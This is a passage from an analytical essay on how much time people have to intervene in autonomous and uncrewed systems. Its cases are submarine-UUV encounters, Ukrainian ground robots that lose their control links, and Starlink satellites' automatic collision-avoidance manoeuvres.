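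His example is the US Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga*, which met the freighter *Santa Cruz II* at night. The cutter's lookouts saw three lights and correctly concluded that the freighter was coming towards them on a parallel course. They did not tell the captain, because they knew he had seen the ship too. But he had noticed only two of the lights and mistook the freighter for a small fishing vessel travelling ahead in the same direction. The ships would have passed safely if he had done nothing, but he turned to port to pass the other vessel. This put the cutter directly in the freighter's path, and eleven people died in the collision.

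Perrow's explanation is that people who have to act quickly build a simple picture from incomplete information and then ignore whatever contradicts it. He also blames the strict hierarchy on ships, which makes officers reluctant to question a captain.

A submarine crew has even less information than *Cuyahoga*'s captain did. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. To estimate the distance, the crew usually has to track how that direction changes over several minutes, often while changing the submarine's own course. A faint contact could be a small object nearby or a larger one far away, and the crew may have to choose a manoeuvre before it knows which.

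An example shows how an avoidance rule could interact with the crew's choice. Suppose a submarine is heading north at 5 knots and a UUV is heading south at 3 knots. They are 1,000 metres apart, on tracks 100 metres apart, and each is on the other's right. If neither changes course, they will pass safely.

| What the UUV does | What the submarine does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its course | Holds its course | They pass 100 metres apart |
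| Turns right by about 15 degrees | Holds its course | They collide |
| Holds its course | Turns right by about 9 degrees | They collide |
| Turns right by about 15 degrees | Turns right by about 9 degrees | They pass about 100 metres apart, on the other side |

The same turn can cause a collision or prevent one, depending on what the other vessel does. This is why the surface rule for head-on meetings requires both ships to turn. There is no such rule under water, and the crew and the machine cannot tell each other their intentions. Satellite operators have a similar problem when two satellites both maneuver to avoid each other, but the operators can share their plans beforehand.

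The calculation assumes that the vessels are at the same depth, which is often untrue. They can also escape by changing depth, but the same difficulty arises if both go up or both go down.

### Four minutes for the crew and none for the controllers

In this encounter, the vessels close at 8 knots, or 4.1 metres a second. If the crew detects the UUV at 1,000 metres, they have about four minutes before the two meet. This detection range is well above Miasnikov's estimate for the noisy waters off Murmansk, but below the few kilometres that the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies gives for a quiet target in complex shallow water in the best weather.

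The crew has no contact gap or message delay, so time is needed only for the crew to decide and the submarine to respond. Suppose the crew needs 90 seconds to judge that the contact is close and choose a manoeuvre, and the submarine needs another 60 seconds to get clear. These figures are illustrative, since real ones vary with the boat, its speed and the crew.

| Detection distance | Time until they meet | Intervention window after a 150-second response |
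|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 24 seconds | −126 seconds |
| 200 metres | 49 seconds | −101 seconds |
| 1,000 metres | 243 seconds | 93 seconds |
| 3,000 metres | 729 seconds | 579 seconds |

With these assumptions, the crew has to hear the UUV at about 620 metres or more to avoid it. At Miasnikov's detection distances, the UUV would hit the submarine while the crew was still identifying the sound. Avoiding a collision therefore depends more on detection than on how well the crew handles the boat.

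The UUV's controllers are in a much worse position. If they hear from it briefly twice a day, the wait for the next contact averages six hours and can be as long as twelve, so the four minutes will usually have run out hours before they learn anything. The chance that a scheduled contact falls within those four minutes is about 1 in 178, and even then they would have to understand the situation and respond.

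More frequent contact could solve much of this. A warning and its reply would take only about 13 seconds to travel over an acoustic link to a support ship 10 kilometres away and back, well within the four minutes available. But the signals could reveal both the vehicle and the ship, and the navy may have sent the UUV precisely to avoid detection.

Autonomous vessels can also collide when their operators have good contact with them. In a US Navy test off California, one autonomous surface boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software problem, another struck its side and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed this and an earlier accident on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external software that controlled them, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in TRT World's *US Navy's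 drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. The officials knew that the first boat had stopped, but the controllers of a submerged UUV would not know if it had.

### A small contact that could be a weapon

Until recently, a crew that detected a small, slow vehicle could reasonably assume it was mapping the seabed or looking for mines. On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had attacked a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk with an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby. The submarine was an Improved Kilo-class boat, which can launch cruise missiles at Ukraine.

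Satellite images confirm an explosion near the submarine's stern and the destruction of part of the pier, according to TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine's Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025). Some observers put the explosion within 20 metres of the stern. The drone had got past barriers at the harbour mouth.

It is less clear whether it damaged the submarine. Russia denied any damage and released a video that did not show the stern. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) judged that the images appeared to support the denial, though not conclusively. The Insider's *Russian submarine attacked by Ukrainian drones in Novorossiysk* cites a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty comparison of satellite images to report that the submarine had not moved by 19 January. A submarine can stay in port for many reasons, so this is at most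 weak evidence of damage.

The attack was deliberate and the submarine was moored, so it provides no evidence about how submerged vessels collide. Whatever happened to the hull, other crews now know that a UUV has exploded beside a submarine and have to take that into account.

The Russian defence ministry has since claimed that the Black Sea Fleet destroyed a Ukrainian UUV. In Mail.ru's *Охота на невидимку*, the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov says the vehicle resembles a torpedo with an electric motor and can wait under water for hours, then attack by following the noise of a ship's propellers. He adds that Russian crews have a procedure for such targets, which is to use automatic cannon near the surface and depth charges further down. Nobody has independently confirmed the ministry's claim, but it suggests that some Russian forces already treat UUVs as targets to destroy.

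A UUV may also be able to attack from a distance. On 13 September 2026, *Excalibur* launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. The British government says that neither Britain nor the US had previously launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed vessel under water (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). It was an exercise torpedo, and engineers had to mount it under the hull because it was too long for the payload bay. The follow-on project with Anduril's Dive-XL will cover command and control and tactics, according to *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (Military Times, 2026). The trial shows that the weapon and the vehicle can work together, but not that a UUV can find and identify a target by itself.

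A well-trained crew could often tell a UUV from a torpedo, since a torpedo is much faster and louder. But a slow, quiet contact could now be a waiting weapon or the vehicle that carries one. If the UUV sent out sonar pulses to avoid an obstacle, the crew might also mistake them for those of a homing torpedo. A crew that believes it is under attack may speed up, release decoys or fire back. Speeding up makes it harder to hear other contacts and, if the submarine is heading the wrong way, shortens the time to a collision. Perrow's point about simplified pictures also applies, since a crew that has decided it is facing a weapon may read the UUV's next turn as an attempt to follow the submarine.

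### A late and ambiguous report

People ashore would learn of a collision slowly and from incomplete evidence. To report by radio, the submarine has to come near the surface or send up an antenna, and a captain who fears another attack may prefer to stay hidden. If the UUV has sunk, its controllers find out only when it misses a scheduled contact, up to twelve hours later, and they cannot tell whether it flooded, hit something or was attacked.

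The first interpretation of a collision may be wrong and may persist. After the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, killing all 118 people on board, senior Russian officers blamed a collision with a foreign submarine. An official inquiry later concluded that one of the *Kursk*'s own torpedoes had exploded. A crew that had felt a blow and heard a small propeller would have better grounds for suspecting a foreign power than those officers had, and after Novorossiysk it might well suspect an attack.

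Governments can contain such an incident if they talk. After the 1992 collision, the two sides quickly arranged for the US secretary of state, James Baker, to meet President Boris Yeltsin, and the United States reportedly stopped some intelligence operations near Russian bases. But both countries had crews who could describe what had happened. The owner of a UUV might not know its vehicle was involved, or might prefer to deny it was there.

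The intervention window can therefore be hours or days for preventing escalation, even though it is only minutes for preventing the collision. A submarine's captain can close the escalation window early by firing a torpedo. Recoverability also differs greatly between these outcomes, because a shipyard can repair a dented hull, as it did with *Vanguard*, but the sinking of a submarine is irreversible.

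### How often they would meet

The ocean is very large and submerged traffic is sparse, which is the best reason not to worry much about this. A commentator in Globeistan's *Nuclear subs collide in Atlantic* called the 2009 collision "a one-in-a-million chance" given the size of the Atlantic.

A rough calculation supports part of that view. If a submarine and a UUV moved at random through a million square kilometres of sea, at an average relative speed of 8 knots, they would come within 1,000 metres of each other about once every four years. Most of those meetings would be harmless, because the hulls would touch only if they were also at the same depth and almost exactly in line. If that happened in one meeting in a thousand, the pair would collide about once in 4,000 years.

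However, the risk grows with the number of vehicles. Five submarines and twenty UUVs make 100 pairs, which would produce a meeting about every two weeks and a collision about every 40 years in the same area. Confining a single pair to 10,000 square kilometres has the same effect. An encounter could also end badly without a collision if a crew mistook a UUV for a weapon and fired at it.

After the 2009 collision, the BBC pointed out that missile submarines use limited, overlapping areas. Navies also plan to send UUVs where submarines are likely to be. Geekweek suggests using the vehicles to watch the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, one of the main routes by which Russian submarines reach the Atlantic from their northern bases. Accidental meetings are rare in the open ocean because traffic is sparse, but they are much more likely in a strait or near a naval base, where shallow or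 noisy water may also reduce the detection distance to a few hundred metres.

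## Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces use ground robots, or uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), mainly to carry supplies to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. Most are low wheeled or tracked platforms that an operator drives from a shelter using a video feed. Unlike the controllers of a submerged UUV, these operators can usually see what the machine is doing and stop it almost at once. People should therefore have more time to intervene on land than elsewhere, and Ukraine now has enough experience to test whether they do.

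### What the mission count covers

Ground robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The total rose every month in between, according to Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026).

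These are the ministry's own figures, and units have a reason to log every mission they can, because each successful one earns points they can spend on equipment in an online marketplace. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) says that Delta, the software units use to plan and report missions, calculates the points after the results are verified.

Some of the growth may also come from wider reporting. Delta began accepting reports of these missions only at the end of 2025, according to LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026). Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, but Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* describes the same figures as the number of units reporting missions. Dividing missions by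 units gives an average of 64 in January and 61 in May, so the growth came from additional units, some of which may have used robots earlier without reporting it.

Because the log records successes, it gives little indication of how often robots fail. Officers' accounts differ widely. In Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025), a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade said his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error. Another officer, cited by the Lowy Institute, said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The manufacturer Tencore told an interviewer in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

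Armed missions are a small part of the robots' work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, Bidochko puts supply and evacuation at about 95% of tasks and combat at 2%.

### Slow vehicles and spare robots

The robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, and Bidochko puts supply and evacuation routes at 15 to 20 kilometres long. A one-way trip at that speed takes 60 to 80 minutes. Most of it runs through what soldiers call the kill zone, the ground near the front where aerial drones can find and hit almost anything that moves.

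By Perrow's criteria, a supply run has a lot of slack. A crate of water can usually wait until the next night, or go by another road or on another robot. Heavy aerial drones or soldiers on foot can carry part of the load. The robots cost about $10,000 each, so a unit with enough of them can afford to lose several.

A wounded soldier waited 33 days in a settlement under Russian control while six robots failed to evacuate him. The seventh succeeded, although it hit an anti-personnel mine and drove 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel, according to Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*. Spare robots allowed the rescue effort to continue after each failure, but the failures prolonged the soldier's wait.

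The terrain removes some of this slack. A robot has to cross the craters, mud and ruins that an aerial drone flies over, and its operator often has a poor view of them. In an account for the Modern War Institute, former US Marine Jorge Rivero describes spending nearly 40 minutes moving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of the robot's four cameras showed what its tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to compare the images. His team and its guards were exposed the whole time.

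A Ukrainian start-up that sells a navigation module says in TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* that a video delay of one or two seconds can be enough to lose a vehicle. At 15 kilometres an hour a robot covers about 4 metres a second, so with a two-second delay it drives about 8 metres on old information, which is enough to leave a road or enter a crater.

When the link fails altogether, the robot usually stops, but Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* (2026) that it either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. If it stops, the fault affects only that vehicle and its load, and someone may be able to retrieve both, though stopping is much worse when the load is a wounded person. Engineers in the 92nd Assault Brigade welded a hook to one of their robots to retrieve stranded ones. CEPA, a think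 tank in Washington, describes its crew trying several times to catch a robot that weighed nearly 270 kilograms with its cargo, then towing it back.

### The evacuation near Pokrovsk

In March 2026, the Ukrainian military reported the rescue of a soldier who had stepped on a mine near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and lost a foot. The road was too heavily mined and too exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so his brigade sent a Bizon robot with a passenger capsule. It had to travel about 12 kilometres each way.

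*Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* (Levytska, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The robot was about halfway along its route with the soldier on board when the crew heard that many drones were overhead and that they should hide. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the forest, so they stopped the robot on the road. A Russian first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers through its camera, hit the robot there.

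The brigade commander heard nothing for 10 to 15 minutes. He reported that they had probably lost the robot, and wanted to launch a drone to check. Some minutes later the soldier called to say that he had no new wounds. He had got out of the capsule and reached a neighbouring brigade's position, and soldiers there took him onward. The operation lasted about 12 hours.

Bidochko summarises the incident as a brief loss of communications with the robot. ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026) reports that the drone strike broke the voice link with the man in the capsule. This was therefore not a case of operators losing control of a robot that still worked. Driving at normal speed can account for only a small part of the 12-hour operation, since 24 kilometres takes about an hour and a half at 15 kilometres an hour.

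The crew received a warning and acted on it in time, but their response left the robot standing on an open road. Nobody can know whether it would have escaped by driving on. The nets, presumably installed to keep drones out, prevented the robot from hiding from one. Later in the mission, tangled netting slowed the evacuation again. This is a small example of interactive complexity, in which two sensible protections interfered with each other.

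The soldier survived partly because people nearby could take over. Perrow counts help that people can find on the spot as a sign of loose coupling, but such help is not always available. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that a drone had hit a robot sent to collect two badly wounded soldiers who could not move. The robot stopped in the open and left them exposed. Their company commander then took the risk that the robot was supposed to spare people, driving into the kill zone in an unarmoured pickup truck, without body armour, and bringing them out.

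### Two and a half hours for 1.7 kilometres

In the second mission, a robot carried a casualty. Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, told CEPA he guided it for another unit, which relied entirely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He said the connection dropped every five metres and the robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres.

Without interruptions, the journey would have taken about 7 minutes at 15 kilometres an hour. If "every five metres" is literally true, the link dropped about 340 times. The robot would have moved for one or two seconds, then stood still for about 25 while the crew regained control.

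Any one of those stops would have mattered little by itself. Each time, the robot waited for its operator instead of driving off blindly, as a designer would want. But the whole route lay in the kill zone, where nobody could stay in the open, and the stops made the casualty's exposure more than 20 times longer. Eugene attributed the robot's survival to luck and guessed that 95 of 100 such missions would fail. His guess is understandable, but it is one officer's impression and not a measured rate.

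The mission also shows a weakness in treating each fault separately. The intervention window for any single loss of contact was comfortable, since a stationary robot does no harm in 25 seconds. The danger was that a Russian drone would find the robot, and this risk grew with the total time on the road. The coupling of an evacuation therefore tightens once the robot sets off with its passenger. A wounded soldier may be able to wait days in a dugout for a better night or a better link, but cannot safely wait ten minutes halfway along the road.

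### What hills, trees and jamming do to the links

Crews use radio, fibre-optic cable and satellites to control their robots, and often combine them.

Terrain is the main limit on radio range. Two antennas 2 metres high on flat land have a line of sight of about 10 kilometres. Hills, buildings and rows of trees shorten this, and a Ukrainian developer cited in Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* puts the usual range at a couple of kilometres. His company puts a repeater on a tethered drone 150 metres up, which extends the range to more than 40 kilometres, roughly the distance to the horizon from that height. The 92nd Assault Brigade uses mesh networks, in which each device passes on signals for the others. These reach about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a transmitter on a small aircraft, and the brigade sometimes sends another robot ahead as a relay.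 Relays get around the terrain, but the mission then also depends on them staying in place.

Jamming means drowning a signal in noise, and older analogue radios are especially vulnerable to it. Some of the noise comes from a crew's own side, which may be jamming drones to protect its soldiers. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, argues that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. This could be true on low ground, where a hill can shield the robot from the jammer, although the same hill may also block the operator's signal.

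A fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem completely, and at least one Ukrainian technology executive thinks it may be the most practical answer. But the robot can travel only as far as the cable reaches, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut the cable.

Hills do not block satellite links, at least when the robot has a clear view of the sky. In January 2026, a Russian operator with the call sign "Yenot" said there were "no obstacles" for satellite control, but added that the sky had to be clear and that it must not be raining. *Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, generalized his answer into a claim of immunity to electronic warfare. He may well have described his own experience accurately, if nobody had yet jammed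 his terminal.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that Starlink is not immune to jamming. Eugene says that a terminal needs GPS to find its position and connect to a satellite, and that heavy jamming can cut the link completely. Russia has also built a jammer for this purpose, the Volna Kupol Garant. Ukrainian crews told Reuters that it can destabilise Starlink over about 20 square kilometres and that they had seen around ten of them, according to The Next Web's *Russia tries to jam Starlink to counter Ukraine’s long-range drones*. If that area is a circle, a road through its centre has about 5 kilometres of unreliable coverage, which takes 20 minutes to drive at 15 kilometres an hour. A robot that stops whenever it loses its link may never get across.

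The crews have an interest in drawing attention to a weapon aimed at them, but Samuel Bendett, an American analyst, also accepts that the jammer has worked on some parts of the front. He told The Insider that its signal makes it a "powerful beacon" that Ukrainian forces can find and attack. The jammer's effect is local and probably temporary, unlike the loss of a whole satellite service, which reportedly forced Russian crews to control their robots from close by with handheld consoles.

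Starlink limits the robots even when nobody is jamming it. A terminal on a robot may get as little as 10 megabits a second, and the poor video holds drivers to about 10 kilometres an hour, according to Pultarova. Vibration, rain and tree cover make the connection worse. A 20-kilometre crossing takes two hours at 10 kilometres an hour, compared with 80 minutes at 15, so a weak connection leaves the robot exposed for longer even if the signal never drops.

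Fitting a robot with several communication links helps protect it against the loss of any one. One robot in Eugene's unit has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best. The links have quite different weaknesses, unlike the generators at Fukushima, which shared the same low ground. But a single fault can still affect more than one part of the system. For example, jamming GPS deprives the robot of its GPS position and may also disable its Starlink terminal. When GPS fails, Eugene's operators steer by landmarks in the video from a nearby aerial drone. Another unit told Kyiv Post that a drone always scouts the route before an evacuation. Ground missions therefore also depend on aircraft with their own links and batteries.

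### How much the robots decide

RAND describes ground robots in Ukraine as mostly remotely operated, with some autonomy for particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. Bidochko writes that most systems called autonomous follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous, but he does not define "truly", so the number is only a rough guide.

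The most advanced known case is a supply mission by Ukraine's Lava regiment in autumn 2026. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reported that the robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention. But according to the regiment's own figures in Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, the robot drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route, and an operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres.

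A different robot had already driven the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. During the mission, the second robot followed this model while its cameras identified the road, its edges and any obstacles. The software chose how to drive and steered autonomously, but people had chosen the destination and the route, and could change the route and the speed on each section.

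The claim also rests on one mission and comes from the unit that helped develop the software. A scan taken beforehand cannot show later craters or mines, so the cameras have to detect them. They might detect a crater, but a buried mine would be much harder to detect.

The commander of the regiment's UGV battalion hopes that one "dispatcher" will eventually manage several robots. Each robot would then have to operate for longer without attention, as in the maze experiments. The dispatcher would probably also know less about any one robot when it needed help.

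### Slow robots and fast drones

The robots' low speed gives their operators more time to react to a crater, but not to an approaching FPV drone. A robot at 15 kilometres an hour takes 24 seconds to cover 100 metres, which is ample time to see a crater and brake. An FPV drone covers the same distance much faster.

The table assumes a drone at 100 kilometres an hour, an illustrative figure, and a crew that reacts instantly.

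| Distance at which the crew notices the drone | Time until it arrives | How far the robot can drive in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 3.6 seconds | 15 metres |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 75 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 300 metres |

A real crew needs a few seconds to react, which uses up most of the time in the first row. Even in the other rows, moving helps only if cover is within reach, because the drone's pilot can follow.

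A longer warning doesn't necessarily save the robot either. On one evacuation by the First Separate Medical Battalion, the robot detected a drone after picking up a wounded soldier, and the crew drove away as fast as they could. A drone hit the robot about 4 kilometres later, on the second attempt, according to Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*. At the mission's average speed of 18 kilometres an hour, that distance takes about 13 minutes. This was long compared with the intervention window, but the crew could only drive faster. The soldier never heard the drone, according to his account, relayed by UNITED24 Media. His armoured capsule protected him from further injury, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit got him out.

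Some commanders want ground robots that can shoot down drones. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion told Rozouvan (2026), in *DDAC 2026*, that he was looking for a defence that "is moving and has autonomy" to counter FPV drones. This is reasonable, since a person might have only seconds to aim. But friendly and enemy drones fly over the same roads, and a friendly drone may be guiding the robot. If the robot's automatic gun shot down that drone by mistake, its crew would lose their view from the air. Patriot batteries in Iraq similarly misidentified friendly crewed aircraft as attackers, even with operators present.

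### Letting a robot continue without its link

Jamming gives designers a strong reason to stop relying on the operator. If stopping would leave a casualty in the kill zone, a robot that can finish the journey alone may be much safer for that person. The Lava commander says one of the main benefits of his regiment's system is that it depends less on a continuous link. The Lanka Robotics module can either hold its course or return to the last point where the connection was stable. Its makers say it has passed tests on a training ground, but that is far from proof that it works under fire.

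Going back after losing the link is more cautious than continuing, because the crew knows where the robot is heading and can expect to regain control there. Continuing is more useful but less predictable. In ten minutes without contact, a robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour travels 2.5 kilometres, and the crew cannot redirect it if the soldiers it was sent to find have moved or another unit reports mines ahead. A robot that stops when it loses its link is out of contact for an unknown time but does very little meanwhile. If it can continue, the loss of contact matters as it does for a submerged UUV.

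When a robot carries water, the likely harm is still modest, since the worst outcome may be a lost vehicle or an injury to somebody in its path. Other robots carry explosives. The 3rd Assault Brigade has released footage of one carrying 12 anti-tank mines in an attack on a building. A reporter for Washington Monthly (2026) watched another team plan a night attack in which three explosive robots would drive for five or six hours to their target. Such a long approach gives the crew many chances to call off the attack, provided the link works. If the link fails and the robot continues, the situation at the target can change during those hours and the crew can't respond.

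### Armed robots and the person who approves the shot

Ground robots carry out "a very small portion" of lethal attacks, according to an officer who accompanied Yabchanka to the Copenhagen conference. In 2025, however, a robot with a heavy machine gun held a contested intersection for 45 days. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a remote operator controlled it, while aerial drones watched continuously for Russian movement and supplied the target information. Kirichenko adds that soldiers maintained and reloaded it every 48 hours.

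A bad burst of machine-gun fire is over too quickly to correct, so a person who decides whether to fire is a better safeguard than one who can stop the robot afterwards. Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps plan assault robots that use AI to find soldiers and vehicles, with a pilot who confirms or rejects each strike. The pilot's role is close to Scharre's human circuit breaker and has the same weakness, since the pilot may trust the software and approve a wrong target.

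The arrangement needs a working link at the moment of decision. If the enemy jams it, the robot must either hold its fire, which may leave a position undefended, or choose targets alone. There is no evidence in the Ukrainian cases that commanders have let robots choose targets alone, but the same pressure that leads designers to let supply robots keep driving without a link will apply to armed robots. The Lowy Institute reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. Its operator could recognise the surrender, whereas a robot permitted to keep fighting after losing contact would have had to recognise it by itself.

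## Automatic collision avoidance by Starlink satellites

Some of Ukraine's ground robots depend on Starlink satellites to communicate with their operators. Each satellite carries software that fires its thrusters, without waiting for an operator, when the estimated risk of hitting another object passes a set level. By October 2026, SpaceX had more than 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, about two-thirds of all active spacecraft in low Earth orbit, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches*.

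Satellites move too fast to avoid a collision at the last moment. At an altitude of 550 kilometres they travel at about 7.6 kilometres a second, and two whose paths cross at right angles approach each other at nearly 11 kilometres a second. They cover the last 200 metres between them in about a fiftieth of a second. Operators therefore have to act on a forecast, and the time they have depends on how early that forecast is good enough to use.

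### From tracking to manoeuvre

The process starts with the US military's Space Surveillance Network, which tracks catalogued objects. Space-Track.org publishes most of their orbits, but these published orbits go out of date quickly. *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?* (2026) compared predictions for 501 Starlink satellites with later data and found a median error of about 1 kilometre after six hours and 12 kilometres after three days.

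Operators can predict their own satellites' paths better than others can, because they know when the thrusters will fire. They can upload a table of predicted positions, called an ephemeris, and a covariance, which describes how far the true position may be from each prediction. SpaceX updates its ephemerides every hour, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* (2026).

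In the next step, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US military unit, screens the predicted paths every eight hours for conjunctions, or close approaches. It warns operators of risky ones through a conjunction data message. The key figure is the probability of collision, which is the chance that the two objects will touch, given the uncertainty in both positions.

In the conventional process, analysts study a conjunction and decide whether to move the satellite. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) gives the usual thresholds as a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 for an uncrewed satellite and 1 in 100,000 for a crewed one. Starlink satellites check the probability on board and move when it exceeds 3 in 10 million, as SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission in its half-yearly report. The software also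 applies criteria based on the predicted miss distance. Engineers chose these limits in advance, and the satellite determines only whether a conjunction crosses them and how to move.

After a manoeuvre, the operator shares the new path and the squadron screens it again, because avoiding one object may bring the satellite close to another.

A simplified formula shows how the probability behaves. It assumes that the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects:

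**probability of collision ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)**

Here d is the predicted miss distance, σ is the uncertainty in the relative position, and R is the distance between the objects' centres at which they touch. The table uses assumed values of 200 metres for d and 10 metres for R.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
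| 20 metres | Practically zero | No | No |
| 50 metres | 7 in a million | No | Yes |
| 140 metres | 9 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kilometre | 5 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| 10 kilometres | 5 in 10 million | No | Yes |

The collision probability peaks when the uncertainty is similar to the miss distance. With much worse data it falls again, because the other object could be almost anywhere, so an operator using the usual threshold may not move its satellite. A Starlink satellite would move in four of the five cases, often unnecessarily.

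### 207,152 manoeuvres in six months

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or one every 76 seconds across the fleet. SpaceX puts the rate at about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one.

The Chinese military reconnaissance satellite Yaogan-36 04C accounted for 1,057 of the manoeuvres. Eight other objects each caused more, including four commercial imaging satellites owned by Satellogic. But the ten objects that Starlink avoided most often account for only about 6.5% of the total. *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* (Bela, 2026) reports that seven of the top 20 objects in the previous half-year were Chinese and together led to 3,732 of 148,696 manoeuvres, or about 2.5%. The workload therefore comes mostly from general traffic and debris.

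The number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of danger. SpaceX reported only 6,873 for the same months four years earlier, but it has since launched thousands more satellites and adopted a more cautious threshold for manoeuvring. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) warns that comparisons are misleading unless they account for both changes. It adds that "risk-reduction maneuver" would be a more accurate name, because moving a satellite lowers the probability of a collision but does not eliminate it.

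Still, the satellites could not safely stop manoeuvring to avoid collisions. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) introduced the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a collision would happen if they did. The paper also estimates that two objects pass within 1 kilometre of each other every 22 minutes in the densest part of Starlink's 550-kilometre shell alone.

In 22 cases during the half-year, a satellite did not reduce the risk as far as intended. SpaceX attributes 19 of these to late or unreliable predictions for the other object. In the other three, Space-Track.org was temporarily down and the warning arrived too late. The outages were a small common-mode failure, because satellites with working thrusters and software all relied on the same website.

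### How small risks add up

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, thinks a collision involving a working Starlink satellite is becoming likely despite these manoeuvres (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). He says each manoeuvre reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible by itself. But he expects the fleet to have made a total of a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, and possibly to make more than a million a year by 2030.

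If each manoeuvre leaves a one-in-a-million risk of collision, the chance of avoiding a collision is 0.999999 each time. The chance of avoiding one across a million independent manoeuvres is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about 63%.

Lewis's figure is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's threshold. A satellite that moves when its collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million may face a risk below one in a million before it moves, so the average risk afterwards could be much lower. The result depends heavily on this figure.

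| Risk left by each manoeuvre | Chance of a collision in 207,152 manoeuvres | Chance in one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 19% | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 6% | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 10% |

Six months without a collision would be unsurprising in any of these rows, so the record so far is not enough to determine which row is right. The calculation also excludes conjunctions below the threshold and objects too small to track.

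Forecast errors are also unlikely to be independent. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that space weather changes air drag in ways nobody can currently predict. A solar storm could therefore spoil thousands of forecasts at once. For the same average number of collisions, shared errors would make long periods without a collision more likely, but also several collisions close together.

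### Dividing responsibility by time

Satellites heading for higher orbits have to pass through Starlink's altitudes. SpaceX usually agrees with their operators on "time-domain deconfliction", in which the transiting satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the conjunction is still a long way off, and Starlink takes over as the time of closest approach nears. If the transiting satellite doesn't move enough, Starlink can still act. SpaceX says the operators don't have to contact each other for every conjunction.

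Perrow thought designers of tightly coupled systems needed to build in buffers like this one beforehand. If the handover came 12 hours before the pass, for example, at least one eight-hour screening would still follow to show that the other satellite had not moved. The agreement also makes it less likely that both satellites will move at once. It does this by dividing up time, whereas air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by dividing up space.

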